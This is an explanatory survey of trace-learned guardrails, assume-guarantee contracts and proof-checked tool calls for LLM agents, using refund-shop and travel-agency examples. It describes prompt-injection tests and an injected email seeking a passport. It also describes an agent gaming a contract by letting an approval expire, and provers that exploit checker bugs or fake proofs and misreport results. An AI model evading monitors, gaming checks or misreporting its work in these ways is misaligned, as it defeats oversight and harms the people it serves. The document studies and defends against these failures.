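Traces record what happened, even if no one documented it. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) turns them into a simple diagram, in which an arrow from one tool to another means the second has directly followed the first. Building the diagram takes milliseconds and requires only positive examples. The diagram can help predict an agent's next step or stop a run that seems likely to fail.

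*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar diagram as a guardrail. It records an agent during a trial period, learns which tool sequences and inputs are normal, and blocks everything else. The trial used 60 ordinary requests for each of two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. In tests on new requests, the guardrail caught 18 of 20 misleading requests and wrongly rejected eight of 80 ordinary ones. Half of those eight were unusually long or slow, and the rest used legitimate tool sequences that hadn't come up in the trial.

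A guardrail learned from a trial's logs assumes that the trial contained no bad behaviour and that anything it didn't contain is suspicious. One learned policy lets an agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25 because those were the earliest and latest times in its logs. Nobody had decided that reading a file at nine in the evening was dangerous.

The same policy is also too loose. Abaev and colleagues describe it as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, but its file pattern ends with an alternative that matches any path without spaces. As printed, it would allow a text file from any folder. A person can spot this mistake by reading the rule, which would be harder with a trained classifier.

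Traces are more informative if somebody has labelled them safe or unsafe. In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with rules written by experts and look for traces that the rules misjudge. A logic program then finds the smallest set of properties that separates the missed dangers from the false alarms. In their example, a rule that blocks all network access also stops harmless software installations, so the method adds an exception for them. The rule still misses a script that reads a password and sends it to an outside server, so the method adds a condition for that too.

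For household robots, the experts' rules missed 35 of 52 unsafe traces and the revised rules missed three. Ma and colleagues' test must have included traces used for learning, because 52 is the number of unsafe robot traces in the whole dataset, although they say they tested the rules on separate data. In another experiment, which held back 30% of the traces, the rules caught 89% of unsafe robot traces, and 80% of their alarms were correct. For agents that run code, they caught 92% of unsafe traces with no false alarms.

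AutoSpec can only combine predefined properties, and each domain had 16 to 24 of them. If no property indicates whether a payment is in dispute, the method can't learn a rule about disputes. It also needs reliable labels. Ma and colleagues suggest using reviewers' approvals and rejections, but these are unreliable when reviewers are tired.

Traces can also show what a tool needs and what it changes. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) infers these conditions by comparing the state before and after each call. This helps when documentation is vague, such as when it says that a calendar search returns a list of events but the next tool needs one event's identifier. The paper uses the inferred conditions to choose which tool an agent should see at each step of a task. Conditions inferred from documentation gave the right tool in 84.1% of 283 steps, and those inferred from traces gave it in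 every step.

The perfect score came from an artificial benchmark, using traces mainly from correct runs of its tasks. Successful runs can show what a tool changes but are poor evidence of what it requires. If a clerk was logged in during every successful refund, the traces don't show whether the refund tool needs a login. A failed call without a login would suggest that it does. Babu and Iyer also warn that real traces may miss rare but important behaviour.

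A rule also can't use information that the trace leaves out. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used recorded attacks to test rules about sequences of actions, and found that what the traces contained mattered as much as what the rule language could express. If the shop's traces don't record that an amount came from the customer's form, no method can learn from them that such amounts are risky.

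### What each method misses

| Method | What it draws on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | People's knowledge | Causes that nobody on the team thinks of |
| Reading documents | What people wrote | Whatever the writers took for granted |
| Probing | The agent's ideas and test results | Dangers the planner overlooks or the test environment lacks |
| Learning from traces | Past sessions | Conditions that have always held, and facts that nobody recorded |

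The hardest assumptions to find are those that are undocumented and have held in every trace so far. Suppose no customer has ever disputed a payment with the bank and then asked the agent for a refund. In every trace, "the record shows no refund" and "the customer hasn't got the money back" are either both true or both false. The guardrail checks the first statement, but the shop needs the second to be true, and no learning method can discover the difference from the traces, however many there are, unless they include such a case.

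STPA and probing can find such assumptions because they cover events that haven't happened yet. The shop can then test each assumption by breaking it on purpose. For disputes, a simulated bank would reverse a payment, and a tester would ask the agent to refund the same order. If the refund goes through, the shop knows that its guarantee depends on disputes reaching the order record. It also has its first unsafe trace of this kind, which a method like AutoSpec could learn from once somebody defines a property for disputed payments.

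## How does a contract record assumptions and assign fault?

The shop's refund guarantee depends on disputes reaching the order record, so the shop has to record that assumption with the guarantee and decide who is responsible for keeping it true. An assume-guarantee contract does both. It is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the environment and G is what a component guarantees if A holds.

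Programmers have long used a version called Design by Contract, in which a piece of code states its precondition, which is what it needs from the code that calls it. According to *Design by Contract (tm), Assertions and Exceptions*, a guide to the programming language Eiffel, the caller must guarantee the precondition but doesn't always have to test it, because earlier steps may already ensure it. If the precondition was false, the bug is in the caller. If it was true and the result is still wrong, the bug is in the called code.

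Some contracts hold only with a stated probability, like those of Bensalem and colleagues, and some come with a proof of compliance, like those of Ciliberto and colleagues. A basic contract without either feature is enough to show how contracts assign fault.

### Satisfying a contract

Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, describe a component M as the set of behaviours it can produce, where a behaviour is one complete course of events. A and G are sets of behaviours too. M satisfies the contract if

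M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

which means that every behaviour of M is either in G or outside A. For the refund agent and its guardrail, taken together as one component, a contract could be:

- **A:** the payment provider pays at most once for each idempotency key, and nobody else refunds the order.
- **G:** the customer gets back no more than the order's price.

Suppose a customer paid $80 and got back $160, so the shop lost $80. If A was true, the agent and its guardrail broke the contract. If a clerk had also refunded the order, A was false, so the agent and guardrail satisfied the contract and the fault lies elsewhere.

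Two checks can catch a badly written contract before anyone relies on it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) calls a contract compatible if some environment could satisfy its assumptions, and consistent if some component could satisfy the contract. For example, a contract is incompatible if it assumes that the order record updates immediately and also that it updates only overnight. A contract is inconsistent if it assumes nothing and guarantees that the agent will both pay every refund at once and wait a day before paying.

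The consistency check tests only whether G ∪ ¬A contains any behaviour, so an impossible guarantee passes as long as the assumption can fail. Xiao and colleagues also check whether all the assumptions and guarantees in a set of contracts can hold at the same time, which catches an impossible guarantee.

### Refining and combining contracts

One contract refines another if it guarantees at least as much without assuming anything more. Suppose the shop's old guardrail assumed that nobody processes two refunds on an order at the same time. A new one that checks and updates the refund total in a single database command doesn't need that assumption. If it guarantees everything the old one did, the shop can swap it in without rechecking the rest of the system. But if the new guardrail also blocks suspended accounts and assumes that the fraud team's list is current, it isn't a refinement, because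 it adds an assumption that the shop may not meet.

Composition gives the contract for two components working together. The formula first replaces each guarantee G with G ∪ ¬A, which doesn't change which components satisfy the contract. The combined contract is then

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) and G = G₁ ∩ G₂

where ∩ means "and". The first part amounts to "if both components keep their contracts, both of their assumptions hold". Suppose the payment provider guarantees, without any assumption, to pay at most once per key. That takes care of half of the refund agent's assumption. The other half remains, so the combined system still assumes that nobody else refunds the order. The shop can now see that it has to do something about the clerk's refund button, because neither component will.

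Composing two contracts doesn't justify guarantees that depend only on each other. For example, a guardrail may guarantee correct keys if the provider's replies are honest, while the provider guarantees honest replies if the keys are correct. Both contracts are satisfied even when the keys are wrong and the replies are false. The formula makes this problem visible because the combined assumption has to rule out exactly that case.

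Tracing assumptions through several components by hand is slow, especially when the rules concern time. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) automates composition for contracts about what always holds and what keeps happening. In its example of a car with automatic emergency braking, the vehicle component assumes that it keeps getting commands to move. The safety component guarantees this only if the road keeps returning to a state with neither an urgent hazard nor a warning. The earlier study that the example comes from assumed only that urgent hazards and warnings each keep ending. Under that weaker assumption, hazards and warnings could alternate forever and the car might never move.

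Contracts for different aspects of one component take more care to combine. Suppose the finance team's contract limits refunds, assuming that the order record is correct, and the privacy team's contract keeps addresses secret, assuming that the login identifies the customer. Merging them produces one contract that guarantees both if both assumptions hold. If the order record is wrong, the merged contract no longer requires the agent to keep addresses secret. Conjunction, another operation that Incer and colleagues describe, avoids this by tying each guarantee to its own assumption.

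They also describe the quotient, which takes a contract for the whole system and a contract for the part that already exists, and gives the least demanding contract for the missing part. A shop that has its guardrail but no payment provider could use the quotient to work out what terms to ask a provider for.

### Contracts for an agent's tool calls

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a monitor that checks contracts against an agent's trace. It grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, a company with which two of the three authors are affiliated.

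The contracts use a fixed set of predicates, which are tests that ordinary code can run on each event. `Call(refund)` is true when the agent calls the refund tool, `Num(refund, amount)` gives the amount in the call, and `OutHas(authorise, p)` is true when the authorisation tool's reply matches the pattern *p*. Other predicates count calls or check permissions. Every predicate belongs to either the agent, like `Call`, or the environment, like `OutHas`. An assumption may use only environment predicates, while a guarantee may use both kinds.

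A temporal logic joins the predicates into rules about a whole session, with the operators "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". Suppose the shop owes $40 on order 1042 and uses a separate service to authorise refunds. With ContrAgent's predicates, a contract for this could be:

```
assumption: always not OutHas(authorise, "expired")

guarantee:  [ (not Call(refund)) until OutHas(authorise, "approved")
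              or always not Call(refund) ]
            and always [ Call(refund) implies Num(refund, amount) <= 40 ]
```

The service must never return an expired approval. The agent must not request a refund before it has an approval, and must never request more than $40.

ContrAgent turns each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that moves between them as events arrive. The rule about approval needs three states: "no approval yet", "approved" and "broken". An approval moves the automaton from the first state to the second. A refund call in the first state moves it to "broken", which it can never leave. In practice, ContrAgent tracks what remains of each formula after every event instead of building the whole automaton in advance, so the computation needed for a check doesn't grow with the length of the session.

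The assumption and the guarantee each have their own automaton, and together they determine the contract's status:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ACTIVE | Neither the assumption nor the guarantee is beyond repair |
| FAIL | The guarantee is beyond repair, but the assumption isn't |
| IDLE | The assumption is beyond repair |

A formula is "beyond repair" when no continuation of the session could satisfy it. Like a fairness condition, a rule such as "after every refund, eventually send a confirmation" can't be broken beyond repair during a session, because the agent could still send the confirmation later. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unmet duty of this kind and records FAIL if the agent still doesn't perform it. FORGE's rules can require an earlier event but not a later one.

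### One refund with two different faults

Here is the same refund, first with a faulty authorisation service and then with a faulty agent.

| Event | Faulty service | Faulty agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for approval | ACTIVE | ACTIVE |
| The service replies | "approved, $40, expired": IDLE | "approved, $40": ACTIVE |
| The agent requests a refund | | $400: FAIL |

In the first run, the reply breaks the assumption, so ContrAgent reports a fault in the environment and can withhold the reply from the agent. Withholding the reply doesn't undo what the tool has already done. This is harmless if the reply is an approval, but if it comes from the payment provider, it is too late to stop the payment.

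In the second run, the agent requests ten times the right amount, perhaps because of text in the customer's return form. ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves and tells the agent which contract the call would have broken. It then removes the blocked call from its record, so the agent can correct the amount to $40 and continue.

ContrAgent can also score recorded sessions after they end, and its verdict may differ from the live one. It checks the assumption first and considers the guarantee only if the assumption held throughout the session. Suppose an unguarded agent refunds $400, which is too much, and an hour later the service breaks the assumption by returning an expired approval. A live monitor would have stopped the refund. Scoring the session afterward gives IDLE, which clears the agent of the overpayment even though it happened before the assumption failed. Xiao and colleagues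 prove that live and later verdicts agree on rules about what must never happen, but only for sessions in which the assumption held.

### Four benchmarks

The only live test used SOPBench, which gives agents customer-service procedures in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. The procedures permit some tasks but not others. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks in each area with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

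| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The other methods were safe mainly because they refused too much. With a weaker agent, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

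The contracts came from the benchmark's own procedures, so the test shows that the monitor enforces written rules well but is weaker evidence that the rules are complete. The contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded traces in which agents had broken a procedure. Correcting the most influential predicate raised this by just 0.3 percentage points, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts lacked.

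A test of ContrAgent on AgentDojo replayed recorded prompt-injection attacks and checked which calls ContrAgent would have blocked. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. A filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools did slightly better, letting through 6.8% of attacks with the same task completion, but it took about 500 milliseconds per call. Another version of ContrAgent let through only 0.79% of attacks, but its contracts came from the same attacks it was tested on. Even the 11.1% result depends on the benchmark specifying which recipients and targets are legitimate for each task, which is information a real shop doesn't have.

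R-Judge contains 571 records of agent sessions, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Its combined score on these two measures was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent.

The last benchmark, τ²-bench, normally checks only whether a customer-service agent leaves the database in the right final state. Claude 3.7 did this in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area, but on every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. Most of these violations were of one minor rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Ignoring that rule, Claude 3.7 reached the right state without breaking any other rule in all four attempts on 19% to 59% of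 tasks.

A check before a tool call typically took between 0.1 and 0.6 milliseconds on a laptop, and 99% of checks took less than 1.4 milliseconds, so the shop would not notice the delay.

All of these results concern the agent's conduct. Xiao and colleagues report no test of how accurately ContrAgent recognises a broken assumption, the ability that distinguishes it from an ordinary rule checker.

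### Satisfying a contract by breaking its assumption

Any behaviour outside A satisfies the contract, even if the component itself causes the assumption to fail. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning the match or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

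They study synthesis, in which a program automatically constructs a system from a specification of the form "A implies G". The program can satisfy the specification by constructing a system that makes A false instead of one that achieves G. In one of their examples, the system must grant every request in the next step, and it may assume that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before getting a grant. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the first request, the environment breaks the second assumption if it makes another request and the first if it doesn't.

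The shop's contract has the same flaw. The agent could get a valid approval, wait until it expires, and ask for it again. When the service returns the expired approval, the assumption fails, so a $400 refund no longer violates the contract. Limiting assumptions to the environment's predicates doesn't prevent this, because what a tool returns often depends on what the agent asked for and when.

A language model is unlikely to discover by accident that it can satisfy a contract by breaking the contract's assumption, but training could encourage it to do so. Xiao and colleagues suggest turning contracts into rewards for training agents. If an agent were rewarded for satisfying "A implies G", it would get as much reward for breaking the assumption A as for keeping the guarantee G, and breaking A might be easier.

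Bloem and colleagues set four goals for a system that handles assumptions well:

- **Be correct:** fulfil the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
- **Don't be lazy:** fulfil them as well as possible even when the assumptions fail. If a flight-control system assumes fewer than 100 planes and a 101st arrives, it shouldn't stop serving all of them.
- **Never give up:** if success isn't certain, still try, because the environment may not do its worst.
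- **Cooperate:** help the environment to meet the assumptions where possible, and don't force it to break them.

The plain formula achieves only the first.

### Proposed remedies

A common form of synthesis also requires the system to keep its guarantees about what must never happen for at least as long as the environment keeps its assumptions of that kind. This rules out a system that never grants a request, because it breaks its guarantee before the environment breaks an assumption. But if the guarantee is only that a grant comes eventually, the rule doesn't exclude such a system, because postponing a grant doesn't break the guarantee at any particular moment.

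Other methods address laziness. One designs a system to tolerate up to *k* violations of its assumptions if it then has enough time to recover. Another is meant to keep any breach of the guarantee in proportion to the breach of the assumption. To meet the goal of never giving up, the system can choose a strategy that no other strategy consistently beats, or hand control to a person before it gets into trouble. Bloem and colleagues compared 11 approaches, and none met all four goals.

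*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) later addressed cooperation directly. In its example, two robots share a small maze. The first must keep visiting two corners, under the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two. An existing synthesis tool produced a controller that drives the first robot into one of the second robot's corners and keeps it there forever. The second robot can't complete its rounds, so the assumption fails and the first robot is no longer required to visit its own corners.

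Their remedy requires a strategy that always leaves the environment some way to meet its assumptions. The first robot then waits for the second to pass, and both complete their rounds. Finding such a strategy takes the same order of computing time as before. But a monitor that sees one session at a time, as ContrAgent does, can't check this requirement, because a single trace records only what the environment did and not what it could have done.

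Designers who have a model of the contract can look for the flaw in advance. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) replaces the system's goal with an impossible one and checks whether the system can still satisfy the contract. If it can, it must be doing so by breaking an assumption. Applied to the shop's contract, this check would reveal the trick with the expired approval. The shop could then assume instead that the service never *issues* an approval that has already expired, an assumption the agent can't make false by waiting.

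Their tool also counts how many violations of an assumption a system can tolerate, and a surprisingly high count can reveal a mistake in the specification. They expected one delivery robot to tolerate a single steering error, but the tool reported five. The specification required the robot to respond to delivery requests only after signalling that it was ready, but never required it to signal.

### Blocking when an assumption fails

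A live ContrAgent monitor is stricter than the formula. It blocks as soon as either the guarantee or the assumption can no longer be met, so breaking the assumption doesn't free an agent to pay $400. *OCRA* (Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta), which describes a tool for checking how contracts fit together, distinguishes "weak" assumptions, which only limit when the guarantee applies, from assumptions that the environment must meet. If the environment doesn't meet one it is obliged to meet, the component doesn't belong in that system. ContrAgent treats assumptions as obligations during a session and as weak assumptions when it scores a recording.

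Blocking is lazy in Bloem and colleagues' sense, so one expired approval can hold up a refund that the shop plainly owes. Blocking also gives an attacker a way to stop the service. A customer who breaks an assumption about chat messages halts only their own session, but anyone who can make the authorisation service return expired approvals can halt every refund. ContrAgent can instead pass a blocked call to a person, which lets refunds continue but relies on that person's attention.

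The shop can avoid some of this by attaching an assumption only to the guarantees that need it. The $40 limit doesn't depend on the authorisation service, so it belongs in a separate contract that assumes nothing. The limit then applies even if the service fails, and an agent that exceeds it gets the blame. ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so this requires no change to the software.

### Faults that the contract can't express

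ACTIVE means only that the monitor hasn't found a fault it can express. If the service approves a refund for the wrong customer and its reply looks normal, no predicate changes and the contract stays ACTIVE even though the money is paid out. The contract also stays ACTIVE if the provider reports a paid refund as failed or the bank has already reversed the payment, unless the shop has added predicates for these cases. For τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues had to omit rules that needed facts from the environment's database. They also assume that the surrounding software reports every event faithfully.

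A verdict that blames the "environment" can also be too coarse to settle who is responsible, because the term covers the customer, the clerk, the payment provider and any other agents. ContrAgent's reports identify the contract that failed, so the shop can narrow this down by writing a separate contract for what it expects from each of them. If the agent caused the failure, for example by waiting for an approval to expire, the report still won't show that.

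Contracts that limit resource use also assume that the software can measure that use in time to enforce the limit. In *Agent Contracts* by Ye and Tan (2026), a contract sets budgets for resources such as time, tool calls and tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The software can count the tokens a call used only after the call returns, so it can block the next call but can't stop the current one from exceeding the budget. In one test, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it.

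If the budget is *b* and no single call uses more than *m* tokens, the contract can only guarantee a limit of *b* + *m*. The possible overshoot grows when an agent delegates work. Ye and Tan require the budgets of sub-agents to add up to no more than the parent's, but each sub-agent can overshoot by one call. Five sub-agents with 40,000 tokens each, making calls of up to 16,000, could together use almost 280,000 tokens on a budget of 200,000. To guarantee 200,000, the parent would have to cap the size of each call and keep 80,000 tokens in reserve.

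## When does a proof about tool calls hold in the world?

Ye and Tan's software can block the next call after an overrun, but by then the agent has already spent the tokens. Ciliberto and colleagues want to prevent the overrun itself. With every tool call, their agent sends a mathematical proof that the call can't break the contract at any moment while it runs. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Their paper also explains, more fully than the accounts of CaMeL or FORGE, what else must be true for such a proof to protect anyone's money.

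### A proof with every call

The proofs are written in Lean's formal language, so a small program can check every step. The agent may have to search for a long time to find a proof, but nobody has to trust the agent, because the check doesn't depend on who found the proof or how.

A contract contains clauses that must hold at every instant. Each tool comes with a model, which describes every state the records could pass through while the tool runs. From the clauses, the models and what the agent can see, the Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. For a call with input *i* that starts when the records are in state *s*, the core of the statement is

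(D(i, s, s′) for some s′) and (C(s′) for every s′ with D(i, s, s′))

D(i, s, s′) means that the model allows the records to be in state s′ during the call, and C(s′) means that s′ satisfies the clauses. The agent may not know the exact state s, so its proof has to cover every compliant state that fits what it sees.

Without the first half of the statement, a call could satisfy it just because the model doesn't cover that call. For example, if the model of a booking tool covered only prices in euros, a booking in dollars would have no modelled outcomes, so "every outcome satisfies the clauses" would be trivially true of it.

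The records can also change while the agent looks for a proof. Between calls, the Airlock runs its own control step, which waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. The agent states how many control steps may pass before its call runs, and its proof must allow for any change those steps could make.

### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses:

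- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A language model, whose prompt is fixed at signing, rates the hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 fee for the agency. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the fee goes back to the family.

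In the example, the agent tries to book a partner hotel, the Belvedere, to earn the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking satisfies the clauses. It asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then books the Aurora, rated 8, for €900. Later, an email tells it to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock rejects both calls because the statements the agent needed to prove were false, without detecting the commission or the prompt injection. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves both facts, and the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family.

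A rule capping each night at €600 would also protect the budget, but it would reject one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which cost only €1,900 in total. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their requirement is the least restrictive possible. Given the same tool models and information, no safe rule can allow a call that fails to meet it.

For this budget, however, the agent only has to prove that its commitments so far plus the new booking come to at most €2,000. A line of ordinary code could verify that, as in the shop's refund check. Proofs become worth the extra work when no simple program can determine which calls are safe.

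### Seven assumptions

The guarantee depends on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | In plain words | Who could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| A1: Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | The checker's programmers, by leaving a bug that an agent can exploit |
| A2: Coverage | Each tool's model includes everything that could happen to the records during a call | The model's author, or a service that changes its behaviour |
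| A3: Control | The control step starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant | Its designer, for example by leaving too little time to close before the deadline |
| A4: Execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked, once and within the agreed number of steps | Its programmers, or a host who tampers with it |
| A5: Fidelity | The records stay true of the world | The payment provider, a hotel, or anyone else who can change what the records describe |
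| A6: Adequacy | If the records are true and obey the clauses, people have the protection they wanted | The parties, by leaving something out of the contract |
| A7: Isolation | The agent can affect the world and the records only through checked calls | The host, by leaving a password or network connection within the agent's reach |

Sound checking is not guaranteed, because AI systems trained to write proofs have found ways around checkers. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited a flaw in Lean 4.9.0 that let invalid proofs compile. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model whose training rewarded proofs that passed a weak check. The model could edit the definitions surrounding a theorem, and it learned to write fake proofs. In a test, 1,003 of its 1,024 proofs passed the syntax check. After the developers repaired the reward,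 only 715 passed, but more of the proofs were valid.

A model can also prove the wrong statement. *QED* (2026), which presents a system for proving open mathematical problems, reports that models strengthened an assumption or proved a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. To prevent this, the Airlock writes the statement itself. It uses the checker's internal language because an agent that could redefine the notation might make the statement mean just "true".

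*OEIS Open* (2026), which tests how many mathematical conjectures language models can prove, takes a similar precaution by comparing each proof with its own copy of the conjecture, outside the agent's container. A second check confirmed all the accepted solutions except those to five conjectures, whose formal statements were defective.

Using several independently written checkers reduces the risk. If the Airlock requires all of them to accept a proof, only one has to be sound.

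### From the records to the world

The argument for safety has four steps:

1. The control step starts the contract in a state that satisfies the clauses (A3).
2. Every later operation, whether a call or a control step, keeps the records compliant while it runs. For a call, this follows from the checked proof (A1 and A4), and for a control step from its design (A3). The tool models include everything that could happen to the records in the meantime (A2).
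3. The records describe the world correctly when the contract starts, and continue to do so (A5).
4. A world that compliant records describe correctly is safe (A6).

The first two steps concern only the records. Fidelity and adequacy then carry the result over to the world, closing the gap that Jackson and Zave identified between a specification and a requirement. Adequacy has a short formula:

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

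Here ρ(w, s) means that the records *s* correctly describe the world *w*. Fidelity requires ρ to hold at every moment, including halfway through a call.

For the travel budget, both conditions come down to simple inequalities. The Airlock pays through a provider that issues payment instructions with spending limits, such as single-use virtual cards. For each instruction, the records are faithful if

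amount charged ≤ provider's limit ≤ amount reserved in the Airlock's ledger

The Airlock must reserve the money before requesting the card, never lower a reservation, and reuse the same identifier when it retries. The provider must never let charges exceed the limit. If these conditions hold, total charges across all instructions are at most total reservations. The contract keeps total reservations within €2,000, so total charges also stay within €2,000.

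The ledger has to reserve money before the provider can charge it. If the ledger recorded a payment only when the receipt arrived, the provider could already have charged money that the ledger didn't show. Reserving first also protects the family after the contract ends, because the reservations already cover any charges that arrive late, as long as nobody can issue new cards.

Suppose the agent has reserved €900, €500 and €500, and the provider lets a hotel charge €150 above its limit. The family has paid €2,050, but the ledger still shows €1,900. Every proof was correct, and nothing would trigger an alarm from the Airlock.

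If the provider is known to allow charges 10% over the limit, the Airlock can reserve the extra 10%. The first two bookings then take up €1,540 of the budget, leaving room for a third night at no more than €418. This requires a weaker assumption about the provider but leaves the family with fewer hotels to choose from.

### What a booking record means

Whether a record stays true depends on what it means. Suppose the hotel confirms a room for the first night and cancels it a week later. The record is still true if it means "the hotel issued a confirmation", but it is now false if it means "the hotel is holding a room", even though nobody has changed it.

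Fidelity is easy to achieve with the modest claim, but adequacy is hard. Even if the records were accurate, the agency could collect its €300 while the family had nowhere to sleep. The stronger claim would justify the payment, but whether it holds depends on the hotel.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a confirmation that commits the hotel to holding the room until an expiry date. The record then supports both claims until that date and only the weaker one afterwards. Before releasing the fee, the Airlock must establish that the confirmation hasn't expired, allowing for any delay since it last read the clock. Checking that the message came from the hotel isn't enough without this commitment, because a hotel can send a genuine confirmation and still give the room away.

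This guarantees that the hotels are holding the rooms when the settlement begins. If the confirmations expire before the trip, the agency can earn its fee and the family can still arrive to find no room. The family should therefore insist on confirmations that last until check-in.

Hotel ratings raise the same problem. The record can accurately show that the chosen language model gave the Aurora an 8 even if the Aurora isn't a good hotel. Its owners may have written the description to get a high rating from the model.

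### Taking the agent out of the argument

So far, the argument has assumed that the agent acts only through the Airlock. Suppose instead that it knows the family's card details and pays the Belvedere €300 directly, when the agent has already committed €1,900. The family is now over budget, so at least one assumption must be false:

- If the ledger doesn't show the payment, the records are no longer true, and fidelity fails.
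- If the ledger shows it, the total breaks the budget clause. Either the model of the operation then running left this possibility out, and coverage fails, or the model included it, and nobody could have proved that operation safe.
- If the parties define the clauses so that the ledger is true and still complies, adequacy fails.

The parties could argue that this agent would never make such a payment, but they would need a new argument for every agent, and each would depend on that agent's goals.

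Isolation avoids this. Ciliberto and colleagues compare each tool call with an imaginary run of the same call in which the agent's processes are switched off, while the hotels, the payment provider and the clock carry on as usual. If the agent can influence a running tool only through the input it gave at the start, anything that can happen with the agent present can also happen in the imaginary run. Evidence about the tools alone therefore applies to every agent, whether it is careful, hijacked or working for somebody else.

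None of the remaining assumptions is about the agent's intentions, but the agent can still act on them within the contract. Suppose the agency has another partner hotel, rated 7, at €660 a night, and a better hotel costs half as much. The agent can book the partner hotel for all three nights, spend €1,980 and satisfy every clause. The family needs another clause to prevent this.

Even with isolation, several other parties still have to be reliable. The hotels and the payment provider have to keep their commitments, and whoever hosts the Airlock has to run the right software. Both parties can check the software through remote attestation, in which the hardware reports what program it is running, but this depends on the hardware reporting correctly. If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent reads, such as emails about the visa.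 It doesn't receive the contents of the passport, because the Airlock hides them from the agent.

### Who answers for each premise

The parties can organise what remains as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. It has the shape of a tree. The main guarantee is at the top, the seven assumptions are below it, and each branches into more specific conditions. Ciliberto and colleagues mark every condition in one or more of four ways: proved, assigned to a responsible party, mitigated, or accepted as a risk. Part of a case for the travel contract might look like this:

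| Condition | How the parties treat it |
|---|---|
| The Airlock reserves money before requesting a card | Proved from the program, assuming that its storage works |
| Only the Airlock can request cards | Assigned to the Airlock's host and the payment provider |
| Charges never exceed a card's limit | Assigned to the provider, and mitigated by comparing its statements with the ledger |
| Hotels hold rooms until the confirmations expire | Assigned to the hotels |
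| The clauses cover everything the family cares about | Accepted as a risk |

These labels record what the parties have done about a condition, not how likely it is to be true. Making the provider responsible for the card limit gives the family someone to claim against, but the theorem still depends on the limit holding. A refund can repair a €150 overcharge, but there is no comparable remedy for the disclosure of a passport.

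An assurance case also helps when something changes. If the payment provider gives a second company access to the account, the parties can trace which guarantees relied on the Airlock having sole access.

Doing all this for every trip would take a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable "capability modules" that package tools with their models, proofs and conditions. The same payment module could serve contracts with different budgets. Combining modules requires a further check that neither causes changes that the other's proofs rule out. For example, a hotel may charge an earlier card while the agent is making a new booking, so the payment module has to allow for charges even when the module is not in use.

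### Writing contracts and finding proofs

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an enforceable contract may not be the one its parties meant to write. Their example is a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates or destinations to match. Their own travel contract has a similar gap. Its formal goal requires a visa and a hotel on each of the three nights, so hotels in three different countries would satisfy it.

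They suggest that AI agents could draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and look for absurd trips that the clauses would allow. The last seems most useful, because a family can recognise a bad trip more easily than a bad formula. However, a model that drafts clauses can make the same kind of substitution that *QED* reports in proofs. During a session, the Airlock prevents this by comparing the proof with a statement formed from the contract. But when a model drafts the contract itself, there is no earlier formal statement to compare it with.

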